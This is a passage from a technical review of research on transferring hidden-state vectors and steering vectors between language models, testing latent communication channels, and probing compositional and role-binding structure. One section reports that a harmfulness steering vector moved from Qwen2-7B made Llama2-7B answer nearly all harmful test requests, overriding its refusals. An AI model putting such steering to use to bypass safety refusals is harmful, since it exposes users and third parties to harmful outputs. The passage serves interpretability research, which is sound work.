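A further test fits this account. Models sometimes store a fact but fail to recall it, and the sender's vector recovered 18 percent of such facts. The controls recovered at most 1.1 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Team Uses Plato’s Key to Transfer AI Signals* (2026). Cheng and colleagues infer that recall can fail because the model represents the subject poorly, even when it has stored the fact. But a sender's vector that already contained part of the answer might have the same effect.

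Much of the shared structure fits into few dimensions. When Cheng and colleagues reduced each model's vectors to their 256 main directions of variation, the rotation kept a median of 74 percent of its accuracy. This doesn't favour either a codebook or a compositional code, since thousands of subjects can each have a separate point in 256 dimensions.

They also chained the maps, applying the rotation from model A to model B and then the one from B to C, instead of translating directly from A to C. This retained a median of 99 percent of the direct map's accuracy. Two rotations in a row make another rotation, so we would expect this result if all three models had roughly the same arrangement in different orientations. Chaining maps is different from chaining inferences, because the vector stands for France at every stage and no step derives a new fact from the previous result.

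### Steering vectors

A hidden state for "France" is a point, whereas a steering vector is a difference between points. To make a steering vector for happiness, researchers record a model's hidden states for pairs of contrasting texts, such as happy and sad prompts. They then take the difference within each pair and combine the differences, for example by averaging them. Adding this vector to the model's hidden states makes its answers happier.

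In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) moved steering vectors for eleven concepts among Llama2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3.1-8B, using a linear map fitted by least squares. Llama2-7B originally gave no harmful answers to the test requests. With a harmfulness vector from Qwen2-7B, it answered 96 percent of them harmfully, the same as with its own vector. Random maps didn't work, leaving the models near 50 percent on two-choice questions.

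The close match is partly a result of the method, because for their main results Huang and colleagues fitted the map on the same texts that produced the steering vector. The steering vector is a weighted sum of differences between the sender's hidden states for those texts. If a linear map exactly reproduces the receiver's hidden states for them, it must turn the steering vector into the same weighted sum of the receiver's differences. Least squares can generally find such a map when there are fewer texts than numbers in a vector.

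Fitting the map on texts for one concept and using it for another is therefore a better test. Across the six sender–receiver pairs, this produced harmful answers 32 to 94 percent of the time, compared with 88 to 98 percent for the matched maps and 0 to 4 percent without steering. So the direction often still works when the map was fitted on unrelated material, but its effect is usually weaker.

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* provides more evidence that models share directions. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used a matrix and a shift to transfer sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into many separate features, between models of different sizes. They found the models' spaces similar enough to recommend training such tools on a small model and moving them to a larger one.

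Steering is closer to recombination than a swap is, because the same vector has to work when added to many different hidden states. But steering may not need much precision. Finlayson and colleagues found that refusing and complying occupy separate basins in Llama 3 8B Instruct, so a harmfulness vector might only need to push the hidden state from one basin into the other. Another result from Huang and colleagues suggests that much of the effect depends on the receiver. Qwen2-0.5B's harmfulness vector made at most 54 percent of that model's own answers harmful, but after translation it made over 85 percent of Qwen2-7B's answers harmful.

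### Controls for latent channels

Some systems let language models send each other long latent messages while they work on a task. Their developers usually evaluate them by task accuracy, but a message may help a receiver solve a maths problem for reasons unrelated to the message's content, such as the extra computation it allows. A swap gives stronger evidence that the receiver uses the content, because the receiver's answer has to follow the sender's item even though the prompt names a different one.

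Two audits from the summer of 2026 aimed to separate these causes by replacing the messages. Both examined LatentMAS, in which copies of one model pass on their key-value caches. A cache holds vectors that the model computed for every token at every layer and uses when it processes later tokens.

In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, July 2026), the receiver got the real message, no message, a message about another example, or one that it had generated itself with the same amount of computation. Comparing the real message with none gives the total effect. The mismatched message divides this total into a part that any message of the right kind produces and a part that depends on the right content. The results, in percentage points of accuracy, were:

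| Model and maths benchmark | Total effect | From a mismatched message | Added by the right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

In the first row, the content of the message helped but the presence of a message hurt, so the channel appears to do nothing. In the last row, most of the gain remained when the message was about the wrong problem. Oddly, the self-generated message in that row was about the right problem but did 10 points worse than the real one, and so no better than no message. These tests used only 40 to 100 problems each, so the individual figures are uncertain.

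*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, August 2026) used 500 examples per condition and varied whether the receiver needed the message. In one task, only the sender saw a list pairing four made-up names with made-up words, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. With the real message, Qwen3-8B answered every question correctly. When the sender had seen a list that didn't contain the answer, accuracy was 23 to 25 percent, about the same as guessing. With a message about another list, accuracy fell to about 11 percent, because the receiver usually gave the other list's answer.

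On standard benchmarks, where the receiver could solve the problems alone, the message's content made almost no difference. For Qwen3 models of three sizes, a mismatched message changed accuracy by less than the 2.8-point average gain reported for LatentMAS. On medical questions, replacing the message with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, whereas a mismatched message lowered it by only 0.4. A researcher who had tested only zeros might have attributed the whole 14.7-point drop to the loss of content.

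Using noise as a control is misleading in the same way. Cheng, Das and Ramnath also sent random numbers with the same mean and variance as the real cache, and the Qwen3 models' accuracy on the benchmarks fell to nearly zero. This shows that the message affects the receiver's computation, but noise can disrupt a model whether or not the model was using the message's content. A mismatched message is a better control because it is otherwise a normal message.

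The near-perfect result on the made-up lists is also weak evidence about structure shared between separately trained models, because a LatentMAS receiver is a copy of the sender. Cheng, Das and Ramnath ran the same task on C2C, in which a trained network translates Qwen2.5-7B's cache for Qwen3-8B. Scores with the real message were 2.0 and 0.6 points higher than with a mismatched one in two runs and 1.8 points lower in a third, so they detected no transfer of content. They tested only one released version of one system, so the result doesn't show that such transfer is impossible.

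*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Interlat, a system that sends a sequence of last-layer hidden states to a receiver trained to use them. On unfamiliar household tasks in a text-based simulation, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 65.4 percent of the time with the real message, 62.2 percent with no message and 61.9 percent with a message from another task. With random vectors of the same mean and covariance as the real message, it succeeded 64.9 percent of the time. The smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B succeeded 57.5 percent of the time with the real message but only 34.3 percent with the equivalent noise. The mismatched-message control is less independent here than in the two audits, because Interlat's training explicitly rewards the receiver for responding differently to messages from other tasks.

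### What success on unseen items rules out

*Plato's Key* provides the clearest evidence that one model can use a point from another. Its test subjects were not used to fit the map, so a lookup table that paired each sender vector with a receiver vector would have no entry for them and cannot explain the 41 percent.

A rotation can succeed even if no individual neuron in one model matches a neuron in the other, because it generally mixes all the coordinates of a vector. The result also concerns only one kind of task, factual recall. Some readers have nevertheless drawn much larger conclusions from it. Trask (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, takes it to mean that different networks learn the same neurons, and that AI companies are spending billions of dollars on copies of nearly the same AI.

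More modestly, the receiver may treat the transferred vector as a reusable part. If one vector for France produced "Paris" after a question about the capital and "French" after a question about the language, it would stand for the country rather than a single fact. The overall accuracy doesn't settle this, because it pools 16 relations and counts each fact separately. It could be the same whether or not the same vectors succeed under several relations. In "The capital of France is", the word "capital" also comes before "France", so the model's hidden state for France may already contain the relation. A strict test would therefore take the vector from a prompt about capitals and use it in a prompt about languages.

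Passing that test would be evidence of reuse, but the receiver would be combining the vector with a relation from its own prompt. It could therefore pass with only a codebook of subjects and its own table of facts about each one.

The 41 percent is also compatible with pockets. Each model could have a pocket for every country and place similar countries near each other, with the two layouts matching except for their orientation. A rotation fitted on other countries would then usually map the sender's vector for France into the receiver's pocket for France, even if that vector had no parts.

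The same is true when the items are combinations. Suppose the sender is model B from the four-item example and the receiver is a rotated copy of it. A rotation fitted on red circle, red square and blue circle maps the sender's vector for blue square exactly onto the receiver's, although in neither model is the step from circle to square the same for red and blue. The transfer works because the sender had already computed the vector for blue square. To test for a compositional code, the researcher has to construct that vector from the vectors for other items.

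## Testing combinations never seen together

To test a held-out combination such as blue square, the researcher fits the map on other coloured shapes that together include every colour and every shape. The map then has no entry for blue square, but the sender and the receiver may each have one, so the researcher also has to send a vector computed from other items.

### Building the split

On a grid of five colours and five shapes, the researcher can hold out one cell in each row and each column:

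| | Circle | Square | Triangle | Star | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | test | fit | fit | fit | fit |
| Blue | fit | test | fit | fit | fit |
| Green | fit | fit | test | fit | fit |
| Yellow | fit | fit | fit | test | fit |
| Black | fit | fit | fit | fit | test |

Each colour and each shape then appears in four of the 20 cells used for fitting. Choosing the held-out cells at random is riskier on a small grid, because it could remove every example of one colour or shape.

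As in a swap, the researcher records each model's hidden state at the last token of a phrase such as "a blue square", by which point the model has processed both "blue" and "square".

If g is addition, three fitting cells are enough to predict a held-out one:

v(red circle) ≈ v(red square) + v(green circle) − v(green square).

Each held-out cell in this grid has 12 such predictions, each using a different combination of colour and shape. If the predictions disagree widely, the steps between shapes differ from colour to colour. To get a single prediction, the researcher can fit v(colour, shape) = m + a(colour) + b(shape) to all 20 cells by least squares.

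In theory, fewer cells would do. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), which studies vision models, proves that if the vectors are exact sums, two combinations per value can be enough for a linear classifier to recognise all the others. That would be 10 cells here, leaving 15 for testing. But the 10 cells must connect all the colours and shapes through shared values. If red and blue appeared only with circles and squares, and the other colours only with the other shapes, no shape would appear in both red and green, and nobody could predict the vector for a red star.

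A 5 × 5 grid may also be too small to show what a system can do. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of networks to communicate about objects with two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 values. Accuracy on held-out combinations rose with the number of possible objects (correlation 0.86), and also rose with variety when the number of training examples stayed the same. The choice of attributes matters too. According to *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), almost no image model generalised properly over shape and size in all the datasets that had both, while some other pairs of attributes were much easier.

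### How held-out combinations leak

Splitting the data by example instead of by combination can spoil the test. Kaszyński (2026), in *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, split by combination. The study simulated balls with five levels of elasticity and five of friction, with 12 scenes for each of the 25 combinations. It held out five whole combinations, chosen so that each level of each property appeared in exactly one of them, which left 240 scenes for training and 60 for testing. If the 60 test scenes had been chosen at random, the training set would almost certainly have included scenes from every combination, and a network that had memorised all 25 would have done well.

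Testing a model on new wording does not show whether it can handle new combinations. *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026) trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights for a language model) on spatial questions. The training data for one omitted 46 of 196 sentence templates, and the data for both omitted four combinations of compass heading and answer. Performance carried over better to new templates than to new combinations, where the adapters scored only 0.50 and 0.33. Something to the south is on the right of a person facing east, but the adapters nearly always answered "behind", which is correct for a person facing north. They apparently used the object's direction without combining it with the person's heading.

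As in the swap procedure, the researcher should choose layers on separate validation items, which here have to be whole combinations.

Pretraining is harder to control, because existing language models have encountered "blue square" many times even if a researcher leaves it out of the data used to fit the map. Using unusual combinations reduces this problem. Lee and colleagues generated sentences by drawing one of 50 words from each of 12 categories. This gives about 2 × 10²⁰ possible sentences, so hardly any can have appeared in the training data, although pairs of neighbouring words may have. A stricter alternative is to teach both models invented attributes and withhold some combinations.

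### Scoring the receiver and the vector

The first score is how often the receiver identifies the new combination. An answer should count only if every attribute is right, because a receiver that mistakes every blue square for a blue circle gets half the attributes right without ever identifying the combination. The options should also include seen combinations. If all 25 combinations are options, guessing scores 4 percent.

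The second score is how well the transmitted vector v matches the prediction v̂ from its parts. One measure, summed over the held-out combinations, is

match = 1 − Σ‖v − v̂‖² / Σ‖v − v̄‖²,

where v̄ is the mean of the fitting vectors. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the mean every time scores 0.

A prediction can have a high match and still be nearest to the wrong item. In model B from the four-item example, blue square is at (5, 4), the prediction from its parts is (6, 3) and the mean of the other three items is (2, 1). The match is 1 − 2/18, or 0.89, but the nearest entry to the prediction is blue circle. Using the vector for blue circle as the prediction scores higher, at 0.94. A useful prediction therefore has to score higher than the vectors of seen combinations that share one attribute with the target. Cosine similarity can mislead too. The transfer in *A Negative Result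 on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* failed even though its vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 to their targets.

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, used scores of the second kind within single models. They reconstructed the vectors of unseen attribute combinations by addition, then measured each reconstruction's error, its cosine similarity to the actual vector and how often it retrieved the right item. Evidence that the vectors combine by addition grew stronger later in training and in deeper layers but weakened at the top layer, so a researcher who tests only one layer could easily miss it.

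The two scores can differ. For example, two copies of model B score perfectly on the first but not on the second. A low match could also mean that the models use a rule other than addition, so the researcher should also score any other rules chosen in advance.

### Who does the combining

A language model that reads "blue" and "square" as separate words can combine them without help. If it receives separate vectors for blue and square, it can do the same, and its correct answer shows only that it understood each part. Comparing three kinds of message helps to separate the receiver's skill from the structure of the code:

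- **Parts:** a vector for "blue" and a vector for "square", at two token positions.
- **Whole:** the sender's own hidden state for "blue square", at one position.
- **Computed:** one vector that the researcher adds up from the sender's vectors for other coloured shapes, at one position.

The parts message measures what the receiver can do with a plain list. If the receiver fails with this message, it may be unable to do the task at all, and the other results are hard to interpret. The whole message tests whether the map puts the sender's finished combination in the right place. Only the computed message requires the steps between items to work on a new combination.

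The computed message is mainly a test of the receiver's layout. Suppose the map is a matrix and a shift, M(x) = Tx + t. Because the shifts cancel,

M(a + b − c) = M(a) + M(b) − M(c).

If the map is accurate for a, b and c, the receiver gets nearly the same vector that it would get by adding up its own hidden states. The whole message depends on the sender's layout as well. The two models from the four-item example show how the results can differ. In each row below, the map reproduces red circle, red square and blue circle exactly, and the message is about blue square:

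| Sender | Receiver | Whole message read as | Computed message read as |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | blue square | blue square |
| B | B | blue square | blue circle |
| A | B | blue circle | blue circle |
| B | A | blue circle | blue square |

Only the pair in which both models have a common step from circle to square passes both tests. Before testing transfer between two models, a researcher should compute the vector from the receiver's own hidden states and insert it into the receiver. If the receiver responds incorrectly to that vector, a failed transfer is not evidence against the sender.

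The latent structure could pass both tests and still be a codebook. The receiver might have a separate region of vector space for each familiar coloured shape, with the regions arranged in a regular grid so that the computed vector lands in the right one. The layout would then be additive, but the receiver couldn't read a combination that had no region. Ruling this out requires testing unfamiliar combinations.

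### Positional disentanglement

Researchers have run held-out combination tests most thoroughly on small networks that learn to send each other symbols. In this field, a code usually counts as compositional if each position in the message stands for one attribute, as in a two-symbol message with the colour first and the shape second. Chaabouni and colleagues introduced positional disentanglement to measure this. For a message of L symbols, it is

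posdis = (1/L) Σⱼ [I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂)] / H(sⱼ).

Here I(sⱼ; a) is the mutual information between the symbol in position j and an attribute a, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The symbol is most informative about attribute a₁ and second most informative about a₂. Its entropy, H(sⱼ), measures how much it varies. The score is 1 if every symbol fully reflects one attribute and nothing else.

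Kaszyński uses a variant that divides by I(sⱼ; a₁) instead of the entropy. A symbol that carries very little information, all of it about one attribute, scores almost 1 on this variant and almost 0 on the original, so the values in the two papers aren't directly comparable.

A code can score low and still be compositional in the sense that one rule covers new combinations. Suppose colours c and shapes s are numbered from 0 to 4, and each message consists of the two symbols c + s and c − s, both taken modulo 5. Neither symbol alone gives any information about colour or shape, so positional disentanglement is 0. But a receiver that knows the rule can recover both attributes from the pair, even for combinations it has never seen. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) reports toy experiments with hand-coded languages, including some that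 mix two attributes by rotating them. Languages that were non-compositional by the usual standard could be learned at least as quickly as compositional ones and generalise at least as well.

This matters for language models because a rotation between their latent spaces can turn a code with one coordinate per attribute into one whose coordinates mix attributes.

### What held-out accuracy shows in trained agents

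In Kaszyński's main experiment, two senders each received a frozen vision model's features of one ball rolling down a ramp and bouncing, and each sent two symbols from an alphabet of five. A receiver had to decide which ball was more elastic and which had more friction. In 43 of 80 training runs, positional disentanglement exceeded 0.4, and Kaszyński classed these codes as compositional. In the other 37, which Kaszyński called holistic, both symbols reflected both properties. A further 20 runs used a single symbol from an alphabet of 25.

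| Code | Both comparisons right on held-out combinations |
|---|---|
| Two symbols, compositional | 79.3% |
| Two symbols, holistic | 75.9% |
| One symbol | 71.2% |

The 3.4-point difference between the two-symbol groups is statistically significant but small. Runs within each group had a standard deviation of five or six points, so a compositional run picked at random would score higher than a holistic one only about two times in three. Held-out accuracy alone is therefore a poor way to tell which kind of code a given pair of networks uses.

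The task was probably easy for holistic codes. Elasticity and friction are graded, so a network can give an unseen ball the symbol of a similar ball and still get most comparisons with other balls right. Even the single-symbol code got both comparisons right far more often than the 25% expected from guessing. The test would be stricter if the attributes were unordered and the questions required the exact combination.

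Longer messages also made accuracy a weaker sign of a compositional code. With four symbols instead of two, held-out accuracy rose to 87.1 percent, although only 35 percent of runs produced a compositional code. But when four senders each saw a different part of the video, all 80 runs had nearly perfect positional disentanglement, and accuracy averaged 98.3 percent.

Chaabouni and colleagues had found an even looser relationship between compositionality and accuracy on held-out combinations. They tested three measures of compositionality in each of 141 settings, and at least one correlated significantly with accuracy in only 4, about as many as chance would produce at the 1 percent level. But most settings had only ten runs, so a correlation had to reach about 0.8 to be significant. Their tests would usually have missed a correlation of 0.43, which Kaszyński found across 80 runs. Both results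 are compatible with a modest relationship.

In these experiments, giving each attribute its own position was nearly always enough for generalisation but wasn't necessary. Across all settings, 90 percent of the codes with positional disentanglement above 0.5 were more than 80 percent accurate on held-out combinations. But in a setting with two attributes of 100 values each, runs with over 98 percent accuracy had positional disentanglement anywhere from 0.02 to 0.72.

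Researchers have since tried to produce such codes deliberately. To teach the "word" for blue, *CtD* shows the sender several objects at once that share only their blue colour. The sender then describes objects with phrases that never occurred in training. It did so perfectly on several datasets, and in some cases it needed no further training after learning the single words.

### Removing one part of a message

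Interventions on the message give better evidence about its structure. Kaszyński froze a compositional sender and trained a new receiver to judge whether ball A's elasticity was greater than ball B's friction, a question the sender had not been trained for. The receiver was right 93.8 percent of the time on held-out combinations. Networks trained from scratch on this question scored 92.2 percent with two symbols and 87.5 percent with one. The frozen code was reusable, but the experiment had no frozen holistic sender for comparison, so the result doesn't show that reuse depended on the code being compositional.

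Kaszyński then replaced one symbol at a time with zeros:

| Removed symbol | Needed for the question? | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of ball A | Yes | −14.7 |
| Friction of ball A | No | −0.4 |
| Elasticity of ball B | No | −2.9 |
| Friction of ball B | Yes | −15.2 |

Removing a needed symbol lowered accuracy by 15 points, to about 79 percent, which is close to the largest drop that losing one symbol should cause. Someone who knows only ball B's friction can guess that ball A's elasticity is higher when the friction is low, and lower when it is high. With five equally common levels, this strategy is right 76 to 80 percent of the time, depending on how ties are counted. The receiver therefore seems to have taken almost all its information about each property from the expected symbol.

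One result remains unexplained. When a new receiver had to place a ball's elasticity in one of five bins from a single message, it was right only 23 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Kaszyński infers that the code represents comparisons instead of absolute values, but each sender sees only one ball, so its message cannot contain a comparison. Symbols that allow accurate comparisons between balls should also allow a rough estimate for one ball.

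Chaabouni and colleagues ran a similar test on a three-symbol code with a positional disentanglement of 0.70, shuffling symbols between messages. With only the third symbol intact, the receiver identified the first attribute 89 percent of the time. With only the second intact, it identified the second attribute 68 percent of the time. The first symbol was almost useless alone, but adding it to either of the others raised accuracy on the relevant attribute to 100 percent by resolving the remaining ambiguities. A researcher who removed one symbol at a time would find a mostly compositional code, with a part whose meaning depends on context.

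The equivalent in a language model is to change the colour component of a transmitted vector, for example by adding v(red square) − v(blue square), and check that the receiver changes its answer about colour but not about shape.

### Evidence from pretrained language models

No published study appears to have run the full test between independently trained language models, with held-out combinations, a vector computed from parts, and a receiver that has to use that vector. Three studies from 2026 cover parts of the test.

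Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Share the Symbol, Not the Vector*, built a codebook deliberately. Their sender reads descriptions of objects and picks words from a shared list of 221, then transmits the words' numbers, grouped by object. The receiver looks up its own vector for each word w and adds it at a position reserved for that object. It computes these vectors in advance by comparing the word with the filler "unknown" in 12 generic contexts:

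d(w) = (1/12) Σₜ [h(t, w) − h(t, unknown)],

where h(t, w) is the hidden state at the word's last token in context t. No vector passes from one model to the other.

To test whether receivers used the content, Li and colleagues described two objects with two attributes each, then swapped one attribute between the objects. The receiver answered a question about each attribute before and after the swap. Across all 25 pairings of different models, the receiver got all four answers right in 72.0 to 98.3 percent of scenes. When each word's number pointed to another word's vector, that share fell to 4.4 percent or less.

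This is a parts message. The format specifies which words belong to which object, and the receiver combines them. For single-token words, adding the difference between the word's and the filler's input vectors at the input layer is the same as letting the receiver read the word, and this simpler method worked at least as well. Results on a harder task depended heavily on the receiver. Each scene had four blocks, one for each combination of two colours and two materials, so a question about the red glass block required both attributes. Three receivers got all four answers right in 94.4 to 95.7 percent of scenes. GLM-4-9B did so in only 41.8 percent with the same messages, and in 70.3 percent when it read them as text.

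All 48 possible pairs of attributes for objects in the main experiment had already appeared in earlier sets of scenes, so it didn't test held-out combinations either. This overlap matters less than it would for a fitted map, because Li and colleagues computed each word's vector separately. But even perfect results on new pairs would show only that receivers can combine words, which wasn't in doubt.

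Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, come closer to testing the steps within latent spaces. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence and in five others, such as one about the word's sensory properties. The shift that a context τ causes in a word w is

φ(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, neutral),

where r is the word's hidden state. In a purely additive code, a given context would shift every word by the same vector. In the models they examined, the shifts varied in size and typically pointed 38 to 50 degrees away from their average direction. Unrelated directions in such large spaces would be about 90 degrees from it. Context therefore does have a common effect, but a large part of each shift depends on the word.

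The word-specific part of the shift is partly shared between models. Hu and colleagues held out a fifth of the words and predicted each one's shift in a target model as a weighted average of other words' shifts in that model. Words got more weight if their shifts in Qwen2.5-7B were similar to the held-out word's shift there. Even with the average shift subtracted, the predictions resembled the true shifts in Llama3.1-8B, Ministral3-8B and Gemma2-9B, while predictions with shuffled weights did not.

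However, the method requires Qwen's actual shift for the held-out word, so Qwen has already combined the word with the context. The result is evidence that the models modify words in similar ways, but it doesn't show that either model's vector for a new combination can be computed from its parts. Hu and colleagues also didn't insert anything into a receiver. Because their words and contexts form a grid, a researcher could hold out individual cells, predict them from the rest and insert the predictions into another model.

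*Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) gives a reason not to assume that the same steps will work throughout even a single model. Howe and Wingate gave small language models several copies of the vocabulary, so the same kind of English text could appear in, for example, eight different sets of tokens. Models from 1.1 million to almost 1 billion parameters mostly learned each copy separately, although they could have learned the structure of English once and used it for every copy. One model with eight copies needed five times as many training steps as a model with one copy to reach the same prediction error.

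When Howe and Wingate gave matching tokens the same initial vectors, training with several copies was as efficient as training with one. The models were therefore capable of better solutions than ordinary training from random initial vectors produced.

Howe and Wingate added translation data, passages that appeared first in one copy of the vocabulary and then in another. The models soon predicted the second version almost perfectly, but with fewer than eight copies they generally still stored the structure separately for each copy. With eight copies, enough translation data made them share more of it. Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered this threshold to six copies in one set of runs.

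These vocabularies were artificial and, unlike most pairs of real languages, shared no tokens. The study also didn't test held-out combinations. But it shows that a model can translate accurately between two sets of representations without unifying them. A researcher who finds a common step from circle to square in English phrases should therefore also test it on phrases in another language, and on combinations whose colour and shape vectors come from different languages.

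## Testing who did what to whom

Adding vectors can be enough for coloured shapes, but it loses track of roles, as the example of the duck and the capybara showed. "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The nurse treated the doctor" would both have the vector

v(doctor) + v(treat) + v(nurse).

Researchers sometimes call such a code a bag of concepts, because it records which concepts are present but not how they relate.

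A model could avoid the problem by using a separate vector for each word in each role, such as "doctor as agent" (the one who acts) and "doctor as patient" (the one acted on). But this would be a codebook of word–role pairs. Knowing the vectors for "doctor as agent", "doctor as patient" and "nurse as agent" would not help predict the vector for "nurse as patient". A compositional code would instead use one rule to bind any word to any role.

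### Tensor products

The best-known rule of this kind is the tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky introduced in 1987. It assigns a vector f to each filler (here, a word) and a vector r to each role. The tensor product f ⊗ r is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is fᵢ × rⱼ, and the representation of a whole sentence is the sum over its filler–role pairs:

T = Σₖ fₖ ⊗ rₖ.

Suppose doctor = (2, 1), nurse = (1, 3), agent = (1, 0) and patient = (1, 1). The verb adds the same term to both sentences, so we can leave it out.

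| Sentence | Plain sum | First column of T | Second column of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the nurse | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (1, 3) |
| The nurse treated the doctor | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (2, 1) |

With these role vectors, the first column is the bag of concepts. The second is the patient's vector, and subtracting it from the first gives the agent's. A linear calculation can exactly recover every filler as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. If agent and patient had the same role vector r, T would be (doctor + nurse) ⊗ r, so we couldn't tell which was the agent.

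A network's hidden state won't look like a tidy matrix, so *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) allows any linear transformation W and shift b, making the hidden state WT + b. Each role then acts as a matrix that multiplies its filler. Wattenberg and Viégas's fix for the duck and the capybara, r = Ax + By, is a special case of this.

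### Sentences that differ only in role

In active English sentences the agent usually comes first, so a decoder that seems to detect agents may only be detecting the first noun. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, avoided this by varying role and position independently. After each sentence they appended the question "Who treated someone?" and the start of an answer, "The". They then recorded the log-odds of "doctor" over "lawyer" as the next word. One family of four sentences gave these results:

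| Sentence | Doctor's role | Doctor's position | Log-odds of "doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer | agent | first | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor | agent | second | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer | patient | first | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor | patient | second | −2.38 |

The sign follows the role regardless of position. Averaging over position gives +8.56 when the doctor is the agent and −1.69 when the doctor is the patient, a gap of 10.25. The main set contained 600 such families. They also used other constructions, such as relative clauses, but only three word pairs: doctor/nurse, teacher/student and driver/passenger.

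The researcher can then train a probe, a simple decoder that predicts the role from a hidden state. If the training and test sentences use the same two words, the probe may learn the entry for "doctor as agent" in a codebook. Testing the probe on a word pair it wasn't trained on is a better check for a general representation of roles.

To learn whether the model uses the information the probe finds, researchers also have to change the hidden state. Suppose they shift the hidden state in a direction meant to make the doctor the agent, and the model then outputs "doctor" more often. The shift may have changed who the model represents as the agent, or it may only have made the word "doctor" more likely.

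The gap helps distinguish a push that favours the word "doctor" from one that changes the doctor's role. Favouring the word raises the log-odds in all four sentences and barely changes the gap. Changing the role has most of its effect where the doctor was the patient, so it shrinks the gap. Pushing the other way should also shrink it, by lowering the log-odds where the doctor was the agent. Dawlah and colleagues define the binding score as the average amount by which the two pushes shrink the gap.

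Any strong push can disturb a model, so the score must be compared with the scores from other pushes of equal strength. The comparison pushes used a random direction, a direction fitted with scrambled labels, and the direction for someone absent from the sentence, such as a chef.

### The verbalizable workspace

Dawlah and colleagues applied these tests to a part of the hidden state that looks like a good candidate for a shared code. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic had described this part in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They look for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later in the text.

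To find them, they measure how a small change to the hidden state at layer ℓ affects the final layer at the same token and later ones. Averaging this effect over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix J_ℓ, an averaged Jacobian. If u_t is the vector with which the model scores token t for output, then

v_t = J_ℓᵀ u_t

is the direction at layer ℓ that most increases the model's tendency to say t. Each token in the vocabulary has one such vector. The "J-space", or verbalizable workspace, consists of the points that a few of these vectors (usually no more than 25) can form when added with non-negative weights.

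The workspace has more influence than its size suggests. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had silently chosen soccer as a sport, replacing the soccer vector with the rugby vector made it report rugby. The workspace part of a concept's vector accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 percent of its variance. Swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the rest.

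Each direction belongs to a word, so any word that two models share gives a pair of corresponding directions. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, fitted a rotation on 6,000 words for each of 56 sender–receiver pairs from different model families, then tested it on 300 other words. Adding a word's vector to a model also affects related words, so the vector for "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". The rotated vectors' side effects on 2,499 other words correlated at 0.72 to 0.78 with those of the receiver's own vectors. The best linear map reached 0.78 to 0.85.

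This is good evidence for a shared vocabulary, but a vocabulary alone isn't enough to tell who did what. Gurnee and colleagues left that question open. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active in the workspace, we still can't tell from that list how the model relates them.

### Probing the workspace for roles

Dawlah and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT at a layer about three quarters of the way through each model. They split each hidden state into its workspace component, built from 16 word vectors, and the remainder. For comparison, they also projected the hidden state onto a random 16-dimensional subspace. At the last token of the sentence, probes trained and tested on the same word pairs identified the role with these accuracies, where guessing gives 0.5:

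| Source | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Without the workspace component | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random subspace | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| Workspace component | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

The workspace does only slightly worse than the random subspace, and the gap is smallest in the Gemma models. But the random subspace is a weak baseline, because 16 random directions in Qwen's 5,120-dimensional space contain on average 0.3 percent of a vector's squared length. The gap between the workspace and the remainder is much clearer. Neither nonlinear probes nor different settings for the linear probe made the workspace outperform the random subspace.

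The near-perfect scores for the whole hidden state don't show that the models represent roles in a general way. When Dawlah and colleagues tested the sentence-end probes on a word pair left out of training, accuracy fell to 0.28 for the whole state and 0.32 for the workspace. Scores this far below 0.5 mean the probes gave systematically reversed answers. This happened for every source, so Dawlah and colleagues attribute it to the probing set-up.

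A linear probe could fail this test even if the hidden state were a perfect tensor product. Exchanging doctor and nurse changes T by

(doctor − nurse) ⊗ (agent − patient),

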